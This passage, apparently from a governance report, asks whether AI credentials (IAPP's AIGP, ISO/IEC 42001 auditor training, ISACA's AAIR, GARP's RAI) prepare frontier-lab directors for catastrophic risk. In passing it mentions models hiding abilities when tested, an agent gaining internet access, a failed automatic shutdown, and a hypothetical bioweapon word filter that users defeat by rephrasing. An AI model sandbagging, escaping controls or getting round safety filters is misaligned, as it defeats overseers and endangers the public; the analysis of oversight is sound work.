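Even the strict count probably overstates how much the exam covers catastrophic risk. In the 2025 version, misalignment is one of three examples in its item, next to "ethics and bias risk" and "complexity and scalability". For most organisations, a system misaligned with their objectives is one that maximises clicks when the company wanted sales, rather than one that resists being shut down. The rules for general-purpose models also include duties on documentation and copyright, which are unrelated to mass harm. If a third of the questions on the misalignment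 item and half of those on the general-purpose model item concerned catastrophic risk, the expected number of such questions would be about one.

The generous count could reasonably include the two items on incidents, one each in III.C and IV.C, which would bring it to about 10–12 questions. Adding the items on impact assessments would raise it further. But the wording of the general items suggests that examiners have ordinary business systems in mind. The 2025 version gives "regulatory requirements or performance issues" as reasons to deactivate a model, which are very different from stopping a training run because an agent has gained internet access.

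"Threshold evaluation" appears in Domain III in a list with data analysis and the choice of model architecture, so it most naturally means checking whether a model is accurate enough, not whether it has reached a dangerous capability. "Threat modeling" is listed next to security testing and probably has its usual meaning in computer security. No item mentions the theft of model weights or a company's use of its own unreleased models.

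### What IAPP has added and removed

The first syllabus, from 2023, gave more space to unsettled questions. Cornelia Kutterer, a member of the advisory board, told IAPP that it covered "evolving safety research" as well as the basics of machine learning and the EU's AI Act. By the time the exam opened, the last of the syllabus's seven domains was called "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns".

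IAPP rewrote the exam in February 2025. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* lists what was removed: the history of AI, content too technical to matter for governance, laws and frameworks not yet adopted, and all of Domain VII. IAPP merged the rest into the present four domains and said it wanted to focus on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions". The title of Domain VII doesn't show that it covered catastrophic risk. But the rewrite made unsettled material less likely to appear, and that includes much of what a director would need to know about loss of control.

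The exam's information page seems out of date. IAPP still advertises there that the credential shows "knowledge of debated issues surrounding AI governance", which sounds much like the domain it removed.

The 2025 version added one relevant item, on ARIA, a NIST programme that includes methods for measuring AI safety, but version 2.1 dropped it after a year. With ARIA included, the generous count for the 2025 exam was about 8–11 questions, slightly higher than now. The strict count was about 2–3, the same as now.

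Version 2.1 mainly changed II.C, which had covered only the EU's AI Act and now covers other AI laws that have passed. In 2025 IAPP had left out US state laws, calling them "piecemeal" and likely to overwhelm the rest of the exam. California's SB 53 became law four months before version 2.1 took effect, so an examiner could now write a question about it. The syllabus does not give the act's title, which contains the word "frontier".

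IAPP reviews the syllabus every year and gives candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content. Notice of another change in early February 2027 would have been due by early November 2026, and IAPP does not appear to have given it. Changes also reach the exam slowly, because IAPP typically replaces only 10–15% of the questions on each exam form each year.

Leaving out laws not yet adopted adds a further delay, which matters most where policy is moving fastest. On 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described a wave of proposals about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use their AI models to build better ones. They include a US House bill that would require quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their research, and a report by California's expert advisers, who warned that self-improvement could outpace human control. A frontier developer's directors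 should be following these proposals now, but under the approach IAPP took in 2025, the exam would not cover them until they became law.

Zweifel-Keegan runs IAPP's Washington office, and the column appeared on IAPP's website, so the association knows about catastrophic risk and informs its members about it. A credential holder who reads IAPP's news could be well informed, but the credential is not evidence that they read it.

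### The textbook

IAPP published the credential's official textbook, the 388-page *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*, in 2026. Kevin Fumai is the lead author, and more than 40 people wrote chapters. IAPP lists ten topics in the book, including regulation, model training, risk assessment and "Cybersecurity threats and resilience".

None of the ten topics is catastrophic risk. The section most likely to cover it is "Agents and emerging technologies", since a discussion of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could easily include what happens when an agent gets around its controls. The sections on risk and cybersecurity might also cover it. A nominating committee could check by buying the book for $95 and looking up "loss of control", "biological weapons" and "capability thresholds".

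Even a good chapter in the book would be weaker evidence of what this exam tests than it would be for some other exams. IAPP separates its training and certification departments, so course writers know the topics but can't see the questions. IAPP also warns candidates that they may have to apply their knowledge to situations that the preparation materials don't describe. A subject also doesn't become part of the syllabus because the book covers it.

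### What a pass establishes

IAPP has defended gaps in the exam by saying that it covers the core knowledge any organisation needs and cannot cover every niche. In 2025 it made this argument about state laws, saying that staff at an organisation subject to one will learn the requirements for themselves. IAPP likewise describes the best practices in Domain I as applying "regardless of industry, sector or size".

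This seems a sensible choice for a general exam, since most candidates would gain little from questions about whether a model can hide its abilities when tested. But someone else then has to check that a frontier developer's directors understand catastrophic risk.

IAPP doesn't present the AIGP as a credential for directors. Its 2024 handbook recommends it to people in compliance, risk management, law, data science, project management and a few similar fields. IAPP has since tried to define who does AI governance work. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026, sorts the work into eight types, using surveys and public job profiles. It has one part for leaders accountable for AI governance and another for professional roles. Casovan hopes to connect the roles to training in later versions but thinks the market has to mature first. If IAPP does this for the leadership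 roles too, the result might show what an exam for people who oversee AI should contain.

IAPP's study guide describes the credential as showing "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", and the exam supports that claim reasonably well. Holders have passed a supervised, identity-checked test on the main terms, on how privacy, discrimination and product liability laws apply to AI, and on the records a company should keep as it builds and uses a system. A director who knows these things can follow a compliance report and ask for an impact assessment that management didn't mention. This knowledge has some value at a frontier developer too, because it has the same privacy and discrimination duties as other companies.

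IAPP goes further on the exam's information page, where it says the credential shows that someone "can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of ethical AI". A multiple-choice exam with no experience requirement can't show that. If two candidates for a frontier developer's board differed only in that one held the AIGP, the holder would probably know more about AI law and documentation, but there would be almost no reason to think they were better at judging whether a model was safe to release.

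## ISO/IEC 42001 auditor training

An auditor's job is to test what managers claim, which is closer to a director's work than most of what the AIGP covers. An auditor of AI management systems reads a company's records, interviews its staff and decides whether its management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001. PECB's Lead Auditor credential is a good example because PECB publishes the full exam blueprint and UKAS has accredited the credential. It shows knowledge of catastrophic risk only to the extent that the exam tests it, which depends in turn on what auditors must check under the standard.

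### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. The clause numbers and titles are identical, according to Coalfire, an audit firm, so a company that already has one of those systems can add AI to it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. In outline, an organisation must:

- define the scope, meaning which parts of its business and which AI systems the management system covers;
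- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess the risks of its AI and decide how to treat each one;
- assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society;
- choose controls and justify the choice in a document called the Statement of Applicability;
- monitor the results and carry out internal audits;
- have top management review the whole system at planned intervals, and correct what has gone wrong.

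An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data governance, bias and suppliers, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 42001*. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why. The annex leaves technical security to a different standard, ISO/IEC 27001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is weak evidence about whether someone could steal a model's weights.

The impact assessment is the requirement closest to catastrophic risk because it concerns harm to society as well as to the company. A frontier developer could hardly complete one honestly without considering weapons and loss of control. But the developer chooses the method and writes the risk criteria, which determine which risks are acceptable. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

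ISO/IEC 42001 has no capability thresholds and no rule about when model training must stop, unlike a safety framework. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and a threshold for biological weapons would be irrelevant to most of these organisations.

A developer can fill the gap by making its safety framework part of its management system. Auditors could then check whether it ran the evaluations it promised before each release and whether the right person approved the result. This would help because a company racing competitors may be tempted to skip its own rules. However, a company that raised its thresholds would still conform if it followed its own procedure for changing them.

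### Could a developer with weak safeguards conform?

Suppose a developer's model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The only safeguard is a filter that blocks a list of dangerous words, and users can get past it by rephrasing their questions.

The company's risk criteria let managers accept any risk rated "unlikely". Its risk team rates a biological attack as unlikely because no customer has attempted one. The team records the filter as the treatment, and a senior manager accepts the remaining risk. The impact assessment notes that misuse could kill many people. An internal auditor confirms that the filter is switched on, and the executives discuss all of this at their annual review.

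The developer has completed every step in the list above. An outside auditor would look for nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard or of the company's own system. Skipping a promised quarterly test of the filter would be one. Leaving biological weapons out of the risk assessment could be another, if the auditor noticed. But the auditor couldn't fail the company just because the filter is easy to defeat, since no clause specifies how well a filter must work.

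The auditor's one good objection is that the standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce valid results, and the absence of past attacks is a poor reason to call an attack unlikely. An auditor who knew how people get around filters could ask what testing supported the rating and reject the rating if there was none.

So the developer could probably conform to the standard, but an auditor who understood dangerous-capability evaluations would be harder to satisfy. The result of an audit depends a lot on what the auditor already knows, so it matters what auditors have to learn.

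### PECB's Lead Auditor exam

The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, and candidates have three hours. PECB assigns 12 questions to AI and management-system concepts and eight to the requirements of the standard. The other 60 are about auditing:

| Domain | Questions |
|---|---|
| AI and management-system concepts | 12 |
| Requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | 8 |
| Audit concepts and principles | 16 |
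| Preparing an audit | 9 |
| Conducting an audit | 19 |
| Closing an audit | 7 |
| Managing an audit programme | 9 |

The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers. A candidate could therefore get all 20 questions in the first two domains wrong, answer the other 60 correctly and pass with 75%.

A minimum score for each domain would prevent this, but PECB's certification scheme, revised in July 2026, and its candidate handbook set only an overall pass mark. Its *Exam Rules and Policies* has no domain minimum either. Only candidates who fail receive a list of the domains in which they did badly, so a nominating committee couldn't ask to see one from a candidate who passed.

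Hardly anyone would score zero in two domains and full marks in the other five. More realistically, a candidate who guesses at the 20 questions on AI and the standard would get about seven right, because each question has three options. If that candidate answers 85% of the auditing questions correctly, the expected total is about 58, two above the pass mark. A candidate who knew everything about AI and the standard but guessed at the auditing questions would have an expected score of 40 and would almost certainly fail.

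Some auditing questions probably also require knowledge of ISO/IEC 42001, since PECB lists the standard's requirements among the things candidates need to know to conduct an audit. The exam is open-book, so candidates can bring the standard, their course materials and their notes. A complete beginner in AI would still find the exam easier to pass than a complete beginner in auditing.

The strict count of questions on catastrophic risk is zero, because no item in the syllabus names weapons, loss of control or the most capable models. The generous count includes three items. One of the eight items in the first domain covers how the standard relates to other standards and to regulation. Two of the four in the second cover the standard's requirements and its annexes. That gives

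12 × 1/8 + 8 × 2/4 = 5.5 questions,

or about 7% of the exam. Even this is probably too high, because risk and impact assessment make up only a small part of the seven clauses that those questions cover. An examiner could set an auditing question at a frontier developer, but the answer would still be about auditing.

PECB's other accredited AI credential, the Lead Implementer, is for people who set up a management system. Its exam also has 80 questions, and more of them are about risk. The same method gives a strict count of zero and a generous count of about 12. The generous count is higher mainly because the syllabus includes classifying AI systems by risk, assessing risk and designing controls. On subject matter alone, the Lead Implementer would be slightly more relevant for a committee choosing between the two credentials.

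### What the sample questions ask

PECB's handbook includes a sample scenario with five questions. For the first stage of a certification audit, a team visits a company that makes AI products. The team reads the company's policies and its documents on how it identifies, assesses and reduces the risks of its AI, and notices that some documents have no version numbers or approval dates. It also checks the site's security rules and watches how people use protective equipment, but it doesn't fully examine the company's technology. At the end, the team gives its conclusions orally.

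One question is whether the missing details would probably become a minor nonconformity, a major nonconformity or an opportunity for improvement if the company did not fix them. The others are whether the audit took place at the right location, whether oral conclusions were enough, whether the team had seen enough to prepare its tests, and whether it had read the documents in a sensible order.

None of the five questions is about what the company's AI does or whether its risk assessment was any good, so an auditor could answer them all correctly without knowing what a dangerous capability is. The risk documents matter only to the question about reading order. Missing version numbers can still be serious at a frontier developer, where a board needs to know which version of a safety framework applied when a model was released.

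Five questions are a small sample. The exam's strength is that it tests evaluation, which IAPP's AIGP exam mostly leaves out. PECB classifies 44 of the 80 questions as tests of evaluation, but all 44 are in the auditing domains, so candidates practise judging audit evidence rather than the safety of a model.

Some of that practice would help a director. The syllabus includes sampling methods, corroborating evidence and auditor independence. A trained auditor might well have asked how Anthropic chose the transcripts for its July search for security incidents.

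Candidates also learn to apply the "benefit of the doubt", which means not recording a failure without clear evidence of one. This is fair to a company whose certificate is at stake, but the habit could do harm when the risk is catastrophic. In those cases an auditor in doubt should usually assume there is a failure, just as OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

### From provisional to senior lead auditor

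Passing the exam does not make someone a lead auditor. PECB awards four grades on the basis of the same exam, and they differ in the experience they require:

| Grade | Work experience | Part of it in AI management | Audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional Auditor | none | none | none |
| Auditor | 2 years | 1 year | 200 hours |
| Lead Auditor | 5 years | 2 years | 300 hours |
| Senior Lead Auditor | 10 years | 7 years | 1,000 hours |

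A person with a secondary education and no work experience could become a provisional auditor. PECB doesn't require a course or limit the number of exam attempts, though candidates have to wait 15 days after failing for the first time. On its digital badge for this grade, *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor*, PECB says the holder has "the necessary expertise to audit" AI management systems, though the holder may never have seen an audit. PECB also mentions its UKAS accreditation on the badge, but UKAS's schedule doesn't include this grade.

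The requirements for lead auditors are more substantial. Applicants need 300 hours of auditing, about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and two referees who are neither relatives nor people they supervise. Internal audits of an applicant's own employer count. It is unclear whether all the hours must involve AI, because the PECB handbook lists them under AI management system audits, while the newer scheme refers to management systems in general. If the scheme's wording applies, someone could earn the hours by auditing information security.

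PECB accepts an even broader range of experience for the Lead Implementer credential. The 300 project hours can come from training and deploying language models or from building software that sorts customer comments into positive and negative.

Auditors renew their certification every three years. Lead auditors have to report 90 hours of activity, which can be auditing, training, conferences or private study. Provisional auditors don't have to report any. The renewal rules don't require the hours to cover new risks, so a lead auditor could renew by doing the same audits as before.

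A nominating committee that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 auditor" on a CV should ask for the exact grade and the names of the organisations audited. A lead auditor who has spent 300 hours inside companies that train large models may know a good deal about how those companies make decisions, but someone who has audited only insurers could hold the same grade.

### BSI's training and the rules for certifiers

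BSI's five-day course has a similar balance. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor*, it spends most of the first two days on types of audit, audit plans, meetings and reports. On the third day, trainees learn how to audit a company's risk treatment plans and AI impact assessments, and how to interview its top management. They write an audit report as homework and take an exam on the last day.

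BSI advises people to know the standard and general AI concepts before taking its auditor course, and sells separate courses on both. The first step of BSI's longer programme, the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* (2024), combines all three courses. Later steps add advanced auditing and practical application. The first step has no formal prerequisites, and trainees must finish all its parts within three years. It therefore guarantees some teaching about AI, which PECB's exam alone does not, but the AI course covers the terms and concepts in ISO/IEC 22989, not the dangers of frontier models.

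The interview with top management is the part of the course most relevant to a board. Auditors learn to ask senior people what they know about the management system and to compare their answers with the records. A director could question executives the same way, but the course can't teach a director which technical answers should cause alarm.

Someone with one of these credentials can't certify a company alone. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body has to appoint the audit team and decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including rules on auditor competence and audit length. It doesn't require auditors to hold PECB's or BSI's credential.

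The audit team as a whole needs the right competence, and it can bring in technical experts for subjects its auditors don't know. PECB's syllabus covers the role of these experts. This is sensible, much like a board hiring advisers, but it means that a lead auditor may have led the audit of an advanced AI developer while relying on someone else on the team to understand the models.

### Certificates that frontier developers hold

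Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advertise their compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received its certificate from Schellman, an American certifier accredited by ANAB (Anthropic, 2025). It described the certificate as independent validation of its framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks" from its AI systems.

The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification is harder to establish. A help article from Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface, and refers users of its consumer products elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not give a scope. The place to check is the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

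OpenAI describes the widest scope. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its AI management system covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in its roles as a producer and provider of AI. The page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but doesn't name the certifier or give a date. OpenAI's more detailed *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which products are in scope for several other standards but omits ISO 42001.

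A scope defined by products may exclude some of the most dangerous models. For example, "consumer and business AI products and models" might not include the unreleased research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

Google's certificate has the same problem. According to Google Cloud, it covers the company's cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. That list doesn't include Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Auditors may have examined how Google runs the app but not how DeepMind decides whether to train a more capable model.

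Companies tend to claim more for these certificates than the standard supports. Google (2024) told Workspace customers that the certificate shows Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly", but an auditor's finding that a company has a working process for managing AI does not establish that. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) lists bias, fairness, security and privacy as examples of the risks the company manages, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

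On a certificate for Google's quality management system, which is under a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint warns that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. It explains that auditors look only at samples. Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 also rely on samples, so the same caution applies.

Anthropic already had its certificate when it left its contractors' chats outside its bioweapon classifiers for eleven months. The Cloud Security Alliance's entry dates from October 2025, in the middle of that gap. The chats may have been outside the certificate's scope, and auditors who work from samples could have missed them in any case. Either way, a director who relied on the certificate would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

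Companies can also advertise the same certification when their models carry very different risks. Schellman audited IBM for its Granite models, which are open and much less capable than Claude. Microsoft holds a certificate that covers a security product and the Azure service that offers OpenAI's models. Catastrophic failure is a realistic concern for only some of these companies' models.

A director of a certified developer can learn more from the documents behind the certificate than from the certificate itself. The scope statement shows whether auditors looked at research models and training, and the Statement of Applicability shows which controls the company left out and why. The risk criteria may be the most useful, because they record how much risk of mass harm managers have decided to accept.

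## AI risk and audit certificates from ISACA and GARP

Two professional bodies now sell AI credentials for risk managers, who usually draft criteria like these. ISACA is an association for people who audit, secure and manage the risks of computer systems. GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, is a non-profit membership body best known for its Financial Risk Manager certification. GARP's syllabus mentions existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity), but the exam probably has only one or two questions on it, and ISACA's syllabus doesn't mention it. A nominating committee might expect both credentials to cover catastrophic risk better than the AIGP or an auditing exam does, because they have "risk" in their names.

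### ISACA's Advanced in AI Risk

ISACA opened the exam for its Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) credential in English on 15 April 2026 and planned a Spanish version for October.

Unlike the AIGP, the AAIR requires candidates to hold another credential. According to ISACA's launch announcement, *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*, candidates need one of 25 credentials and experience in IT risk or advisory roles. ISACA's current instructions list 27 credentials and don't mention a separate experience requirement. Thirteen of these are accounting qualifications, including the American, Canadian and Japanese CPAs. The others are in fields such as information security, internal audit, privacy and risk management.

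None of the 27 is in AI, so people who are new to AI can meet the requirement, but only if they have experience in risk or audit. Many boards already have an accountant who could register for the exam.

Candidates who pass the AAIR exam have five years to apply for the certification. They pay a $50 fee and agree to follow a code of ethics and a continuing education policy. Because of that policy, and because the exam doesn't depend on a particular course, the AAIR has the form of a certification of persons.

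The exam has 90 questions. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* divides them into three domains by percentage, which works out roughly as follows:

| Domain | Share | Questions | Subtopics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk governance and framework integration | 37% | 33 | 6 |
| AI life cycle risk management | 21% | 19 | 4 |
| AI risk programme management | 42% | 38 | 6 |

The outline also lists 23 tasks that the exam tests. Many involve fitting AI into a company's existing systems, such as its risk register, staff training and incident plans. Others concern suppliers and contracts. Lagonsin (2026), in *ISACA launches AI risk certification amid governance gap*, describes the intended holder as an experienced practitioner who has to oversee AI inside their own organisation. Most such people work for companies that deploy AI, although frontier developers employ them too.

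One task is to include AI in the risk reports that go to the board, so an AAIR holder is more likely to write board papers than to be a director. Knowing how to write such a paper would still help someone question one. Five of the tasks also use the verb "evaluate", a skill the AIGP mostly leaves out, though its value depends on the criteria candidates learn to evaluate against.

### Risk measured against the company's own tolerance

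Three of the AAIR tasks refer to the organisation's own limits on risk. Task 3 is to develop a risk framework that includes "acceptable risk tolerance levels". Task 9 is to judge uses of AI "based on the organization's risk appetite", and task 16 is to judge whether controls keep risk "within the organization's risk tolerance". Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to reach its goals, and tolerance is how much of a particular risk it will accept.

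This approach works well when the organisation bears the loss. If a retailer's pricing software fails, the retailer loses money, and its managers are the right people to decide how much it can stand to lose. The approach works less well when most of the loss would fall on other people, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a model. The release would add $300 million in profit but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, even if a court made it pay everything it had. The release is therefore worth at least $200 million to the company. When everyone else's losses are included, it has an expected net loss of $200 million, leaving aside any benefit to customers.

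A risk manager who compared only the company's expected loss with its tolerance could approve this release without making a mistake. The figures also leave out deaths, which a tolerance expressed in money may not include.

A company's board could set its risk tolerance differently, for example by deciding that the yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack must stay below one in a million, whatever the profit. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity also pushes companies to consider outsiders. The AAIR outline touches on outsiders too, in a subtopic on "ethical and societal implications" and in task 19, which covers impacts that include safety.

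In tasks 9 and 16, the risk tolerance is already set, so a candidate who correctly finds that a risk is within it has answered the question, even if the tolerance is far too high. That is reasonable for an employee, who shouldn't replace the company's limits with personal ones, but a director's position is different because the board approves those limits. Task 3 is closer to the board's work. A good exam question on it might ask whose losses a tolerance level should include, though the task's wording doesn't require such a question.

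### Counting the AAIR questions

The strict count is zero. None of the 16 subtopics or 23 tasks names weapons, loss of control, frontier models or catastrophic harm.

For the generous count, five subtopics could apply to catastrophic risk: legal compliance and societal implications in the first domain, model training and testing in the second, and risk scenarios and incident response in the third. That gives

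33.3 × 2/6 + 18.9 × 1/4 + 37.8 × 2/6 ≈ 28 questions,

or nearly a third of the exam. This is a far higher share than the AIGP's or PECB's, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the AAIR covers the subject better. The AAIR's subtopics are very broad, so each one that could apply brings in five or six questions. Adding the subtopics on risk treatment and controls, which would be easy to justify, raises the count to about 41. A figure that moves this much depends more on the reader's choices than on the exam.

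The tasks are more specific, but ISACA doesn't say how many questions each one gets. If it spread the 90 questions evenly, each task would get about four. Task 19 covers safety along with ethics, bias, privacy and ESG (environmental, social and governance matters), so safety might get one question at most. That question could easily be about an everyday hazard, such as a warehouse robot, rather than catastrophic risk.

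Task 23, which is to assess "human oversight controls at critical decision points", could cover loss of control. The failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI in September was a problem with this kind of control. In most companies, though, the critical decision would be whether to refuse someone a loan or a job, and the control would be a person who reviews the refusal.

The "Disaster Recovery" subtopic is less relevant to catastrophic risk than it sounds. It appears next to incident response, business continuity and "BIA", or business impact analysis, which estimates how an interruption would affect the organisation. Disaster recovery here means getting the company's systems running again, usually after a data centre fails.

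A committee that wants better evidence could buy access to ISACA's pool of more than 200 practice questions. If 1.5% of the real exam questions concerned catastrophic risk, a representative set of 200 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. So if the committee read them all and found none, the true share would probably be below 1.5%, or about one question per exam. ISACA may not have chosen the practice questions to be representative, but a pool this size is still much more informative than the handful of samples that PECB and IAPP give away.

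### ISACA's other AI credentials

ISACA sells two other AI credentials, which also build on earlier qualifications. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for experienced auditors, and ISACA later opened it to more accountants. It covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and the use of AI tools in auditing. Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) requires one of two senior security certifications, CISM or CISSP (ISACA, *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*). Its exam has 90 questions, 31% of them on governance and programme management (ISACA, *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*). Holders renew it every three years (O*NET OnLine, *Certification*). The AAISM is probably the more useful of the two to a frontier developer, because someone who can protect AI systems from attackers is better placed to ask who could steal a model's weights, though a hospital needs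 many of the same skills to protect a chatbot it has bought.

*AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ISACA was taking applications for a beta version (a trial run) of a fourth credential, in AI governance, and planned to launch it in early 2027. That schedule is plausible, because the AAIR exam opened four months after 16 December, the date by which ISACA had planned to approve its beta participants.

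ISACA does not appear to have published an outline of the governance exam, so nobody outside the trial can yet count its questions. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, said the aim was to help people with "controlling and governing AI rather than having AI on the loose". He was talking about auditors, security staff and risk managers whose employers are adopting AI, though the phrase may sound like a reference to loss of control. In the same article, Maundrill gives privacy, bias and security as the examples of AI risk in ISACA's earlier research. The new exam will probably have a similar focus, though the outline could show otherwise.

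Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current*, reports that ISACA is updating its certifications and training more quickly because of AI. It may therefore be able to add new subjects faster than it used to, but this would help only if they included catastrophic risk. The sessions at its European conference in October ranged from data privacy to ransomware, and AI came up in almost all of them. Attending such sessions earns credit towards keeping an ISACA certification.

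### GARP's Risk and AI certificate

GARP's Risk and AI (RAI) credential is a certificate programme in both name and form. GARP (2024) announced it in June 2024 as a "certificate program", the exam tests a curriculum that GARP writes, and holders don't have to renew it. GARP's *RAI Program and Exam* says continuing education is "strongly encouraged" but not mandatory, so someone who passed in 2025 can keep the certificate without learning anything more about AI.

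The exam has 80 equally weighted multiple-choice questions, and candidates have four hours. Most questions stand alone, but three or four may share a scenario. According to GARP's *RAI Certificate*, the programme costs from $400 and takes 100–130 hours of preparation on average, more than three times the minimum IAPP recommends for the AIGP. GARP's intended candidates include executives and students.

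Candidates probably spend much of the extra time learning how AI works. The largest of the five modules has ten chapters on methods, from regression to large language models, and they require some mathematics. Module 3 covers the risks and makes up 15–25% of the exam.

The description of Module 3 in GARP's *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標*, the Japanese edition of the study guide, lists risks beyond bias and opaque models, including risks to human autonomy, manipulation by AI, reputational risk, 存続に関わるリスク and global risks. The Japanese phrase literally means "risks to continued existence", and "existential risk" is the natural translation. It more likely refers to the survival of humanity than of a company, because global risks come next in the list, though the company meaning is possible because the phrase comes straight after reputational risk. The exact English term is in the English edition, GARP's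 *2026 RAI Study Guide and Learning Objectives* (2025).

In either sense, this goes further than the syllabuses of IAPP, PECB and ISACA. Part of the reason may be the committee that developed the programme, which includes academics, AI consultants and staff of banks such as Deutsche Bank, JP Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo. One of the academics, Carina Prunkl, is a former senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre known for its research on existential risk. Prunkl's own work is mainly on fairness, autonomy and community governance.

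### How many RAI questions could concern catastrophic risk

A topic mentioned in a module's description may not appear on the exam. GARP also lists learning objectives for each module, which state what candidates should be able to do. None of the ten objectives for Module 3 mentions existential risk. The closest is to describe "global challenges and risks" related to AI.

Module 3 has 12–20 of the 80 questions. If GARP spreads them evenly over the ten objectives, the strict count is

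12 × 1/10 to 20 × 1/10 = 1.2 to 2 questions,

or about 2% of the exam. Existential risk might instead belong under the objective on autonomy, safety and well-being. Including both objectives would double the count to 2–4. On the other hand, "global challenges" could also take in unemployment, inequality or energy use, none of which is catastrophic risk in the sense used here.

GARP says the exam covers the whole curriculum, but it doesn't promise a question on every objective. If Module 3 had 16 questions and examiners picked an objective at random for each, about 19% of exams would have no question on global challenges and risks.

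The generous count adds five more objectives: one in Module 1 on how AI exposes society to risk, two in Module 3 on risks to autonomy and safety and on the particular risks of generative AI, one in Module 4 on regulation, and one in Module 5 on the governance of generative AI. The table uses the midpoint of each module's range.

| Module | Questions | Objectives | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
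| 1. AI and risk | 8 | 8 | none | 1.0 |
| 2. Tools and techniques | 24 | 72 | none | none |
| 3. Risks and risk factors | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 4. Responsible and ethical AI | 16 | 6 | none | 2.7 |
| 5. Data and AI model governance | 16 | 11 | none | 1.5 |
| Total | 80 | 107 | about 2 | about 10 |

Fairness gets much more space, with four of the ten objectives in Module 3 (about six questions) and another objective in Module 4. This makes sense for GARP's usual candidates, because a bank can break the law with a biased credit model but is unlikely to build a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The study guide says that Module 5 focuses on finance because regulators formally supervise the sector. Most of the optional case studies are also financial, with topics such as loan defaults, credit scoring and investment returns.

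The public can't see what the curriculum teaches about existential risk, or at what length. According to GARP's *RAI Study Materials*, the full text is available only to registered candidates and buyers of the printed book, which costs $300 for people who aren't taking the exam. A nominating committee could easily afford the book and would learn more from it than from further calculation. The committee would need to look for an explanation of how developers test for dangerous capabilities, whether or not it uses the word "existential".

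### What GARP's technical chapters add

Module 2 may be the most useful part of the RAI for a frontier developer's director, although it scores zero on both counts. Candidates learn why developers keep test data separate from training data, and what overfitting is (a model doing well on the data it learned from and badly on anything new). A director who understands this is more likely to ask whether a model scored well on an alignment benchmark only because it had trained on similar questions. The module also covers reinforcement learning, how companies train language models, and the difficulty of measuring how well generative AI performs.

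That knowledge has limits. The difficulty of measuring generative AI is one of 72 objectives in Module 2, so it would get less than half a question on average. Module 5 covers model validation, which normally tests whether a model does its intended job well enough. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what else the model could do, perhaps for a user trying to cause harm. A credit model can pass validation by predicting defaults accurately, but accuracy at an intended task is very weak evidence of whether a language model could help build a weapon.

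Some of the vocabulary also overlaps. Module 2 has an objective on choosing a "threshold" according to business needs, meaning the score above which a model assigns a case to a given category, such as loans likely to default. This is unrelated to the capability thresholds in a safety framework.

### Choosing between the two

| | ISACA's AAIR | GARP's RAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of credential | certification of persons | certificate programme |
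| Entry requirement | one of 27 other credentials | open to students |
| Questions | 90 | 80 |
| Strict count | 0 | 1–2 |
| Generous count | about 28 | about 10 |
| Continuing education | required | voluntary |

The AAIR looks stronger by the usual standards of credentials, since it requires an earlier qualification and continuing education. But the RAI has the better syllabus for someone who wants to understand how AI models work and what could go wrong with them. The RAI would probably be the better use of time for a director with a finance background and no knowledge of AI. The AAIR seems better suited to the staff who keep a developer's risk register and report to its board.

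Neither outline mentions capability thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of unreleased models inside a company or the decision to stop a training run. Both cover the end of a model's life, which ISACA calls "decommissioning", but this normally means retiring a system that the company no longer needs. A board is more likely to face a decision about a model that executives badly want to keep, when the evidence of danger is incomplete.

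GARP's mention of existential risk could mislead a committee that only searched syllabuses for the term. A candidate might correctly pick "loss of human control over advanced AI" from four possible examples of an existential risk and still not know what to ask when a board paper reports that a new model fell just below the company's threshold.

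## AI courses and certificates for board directors

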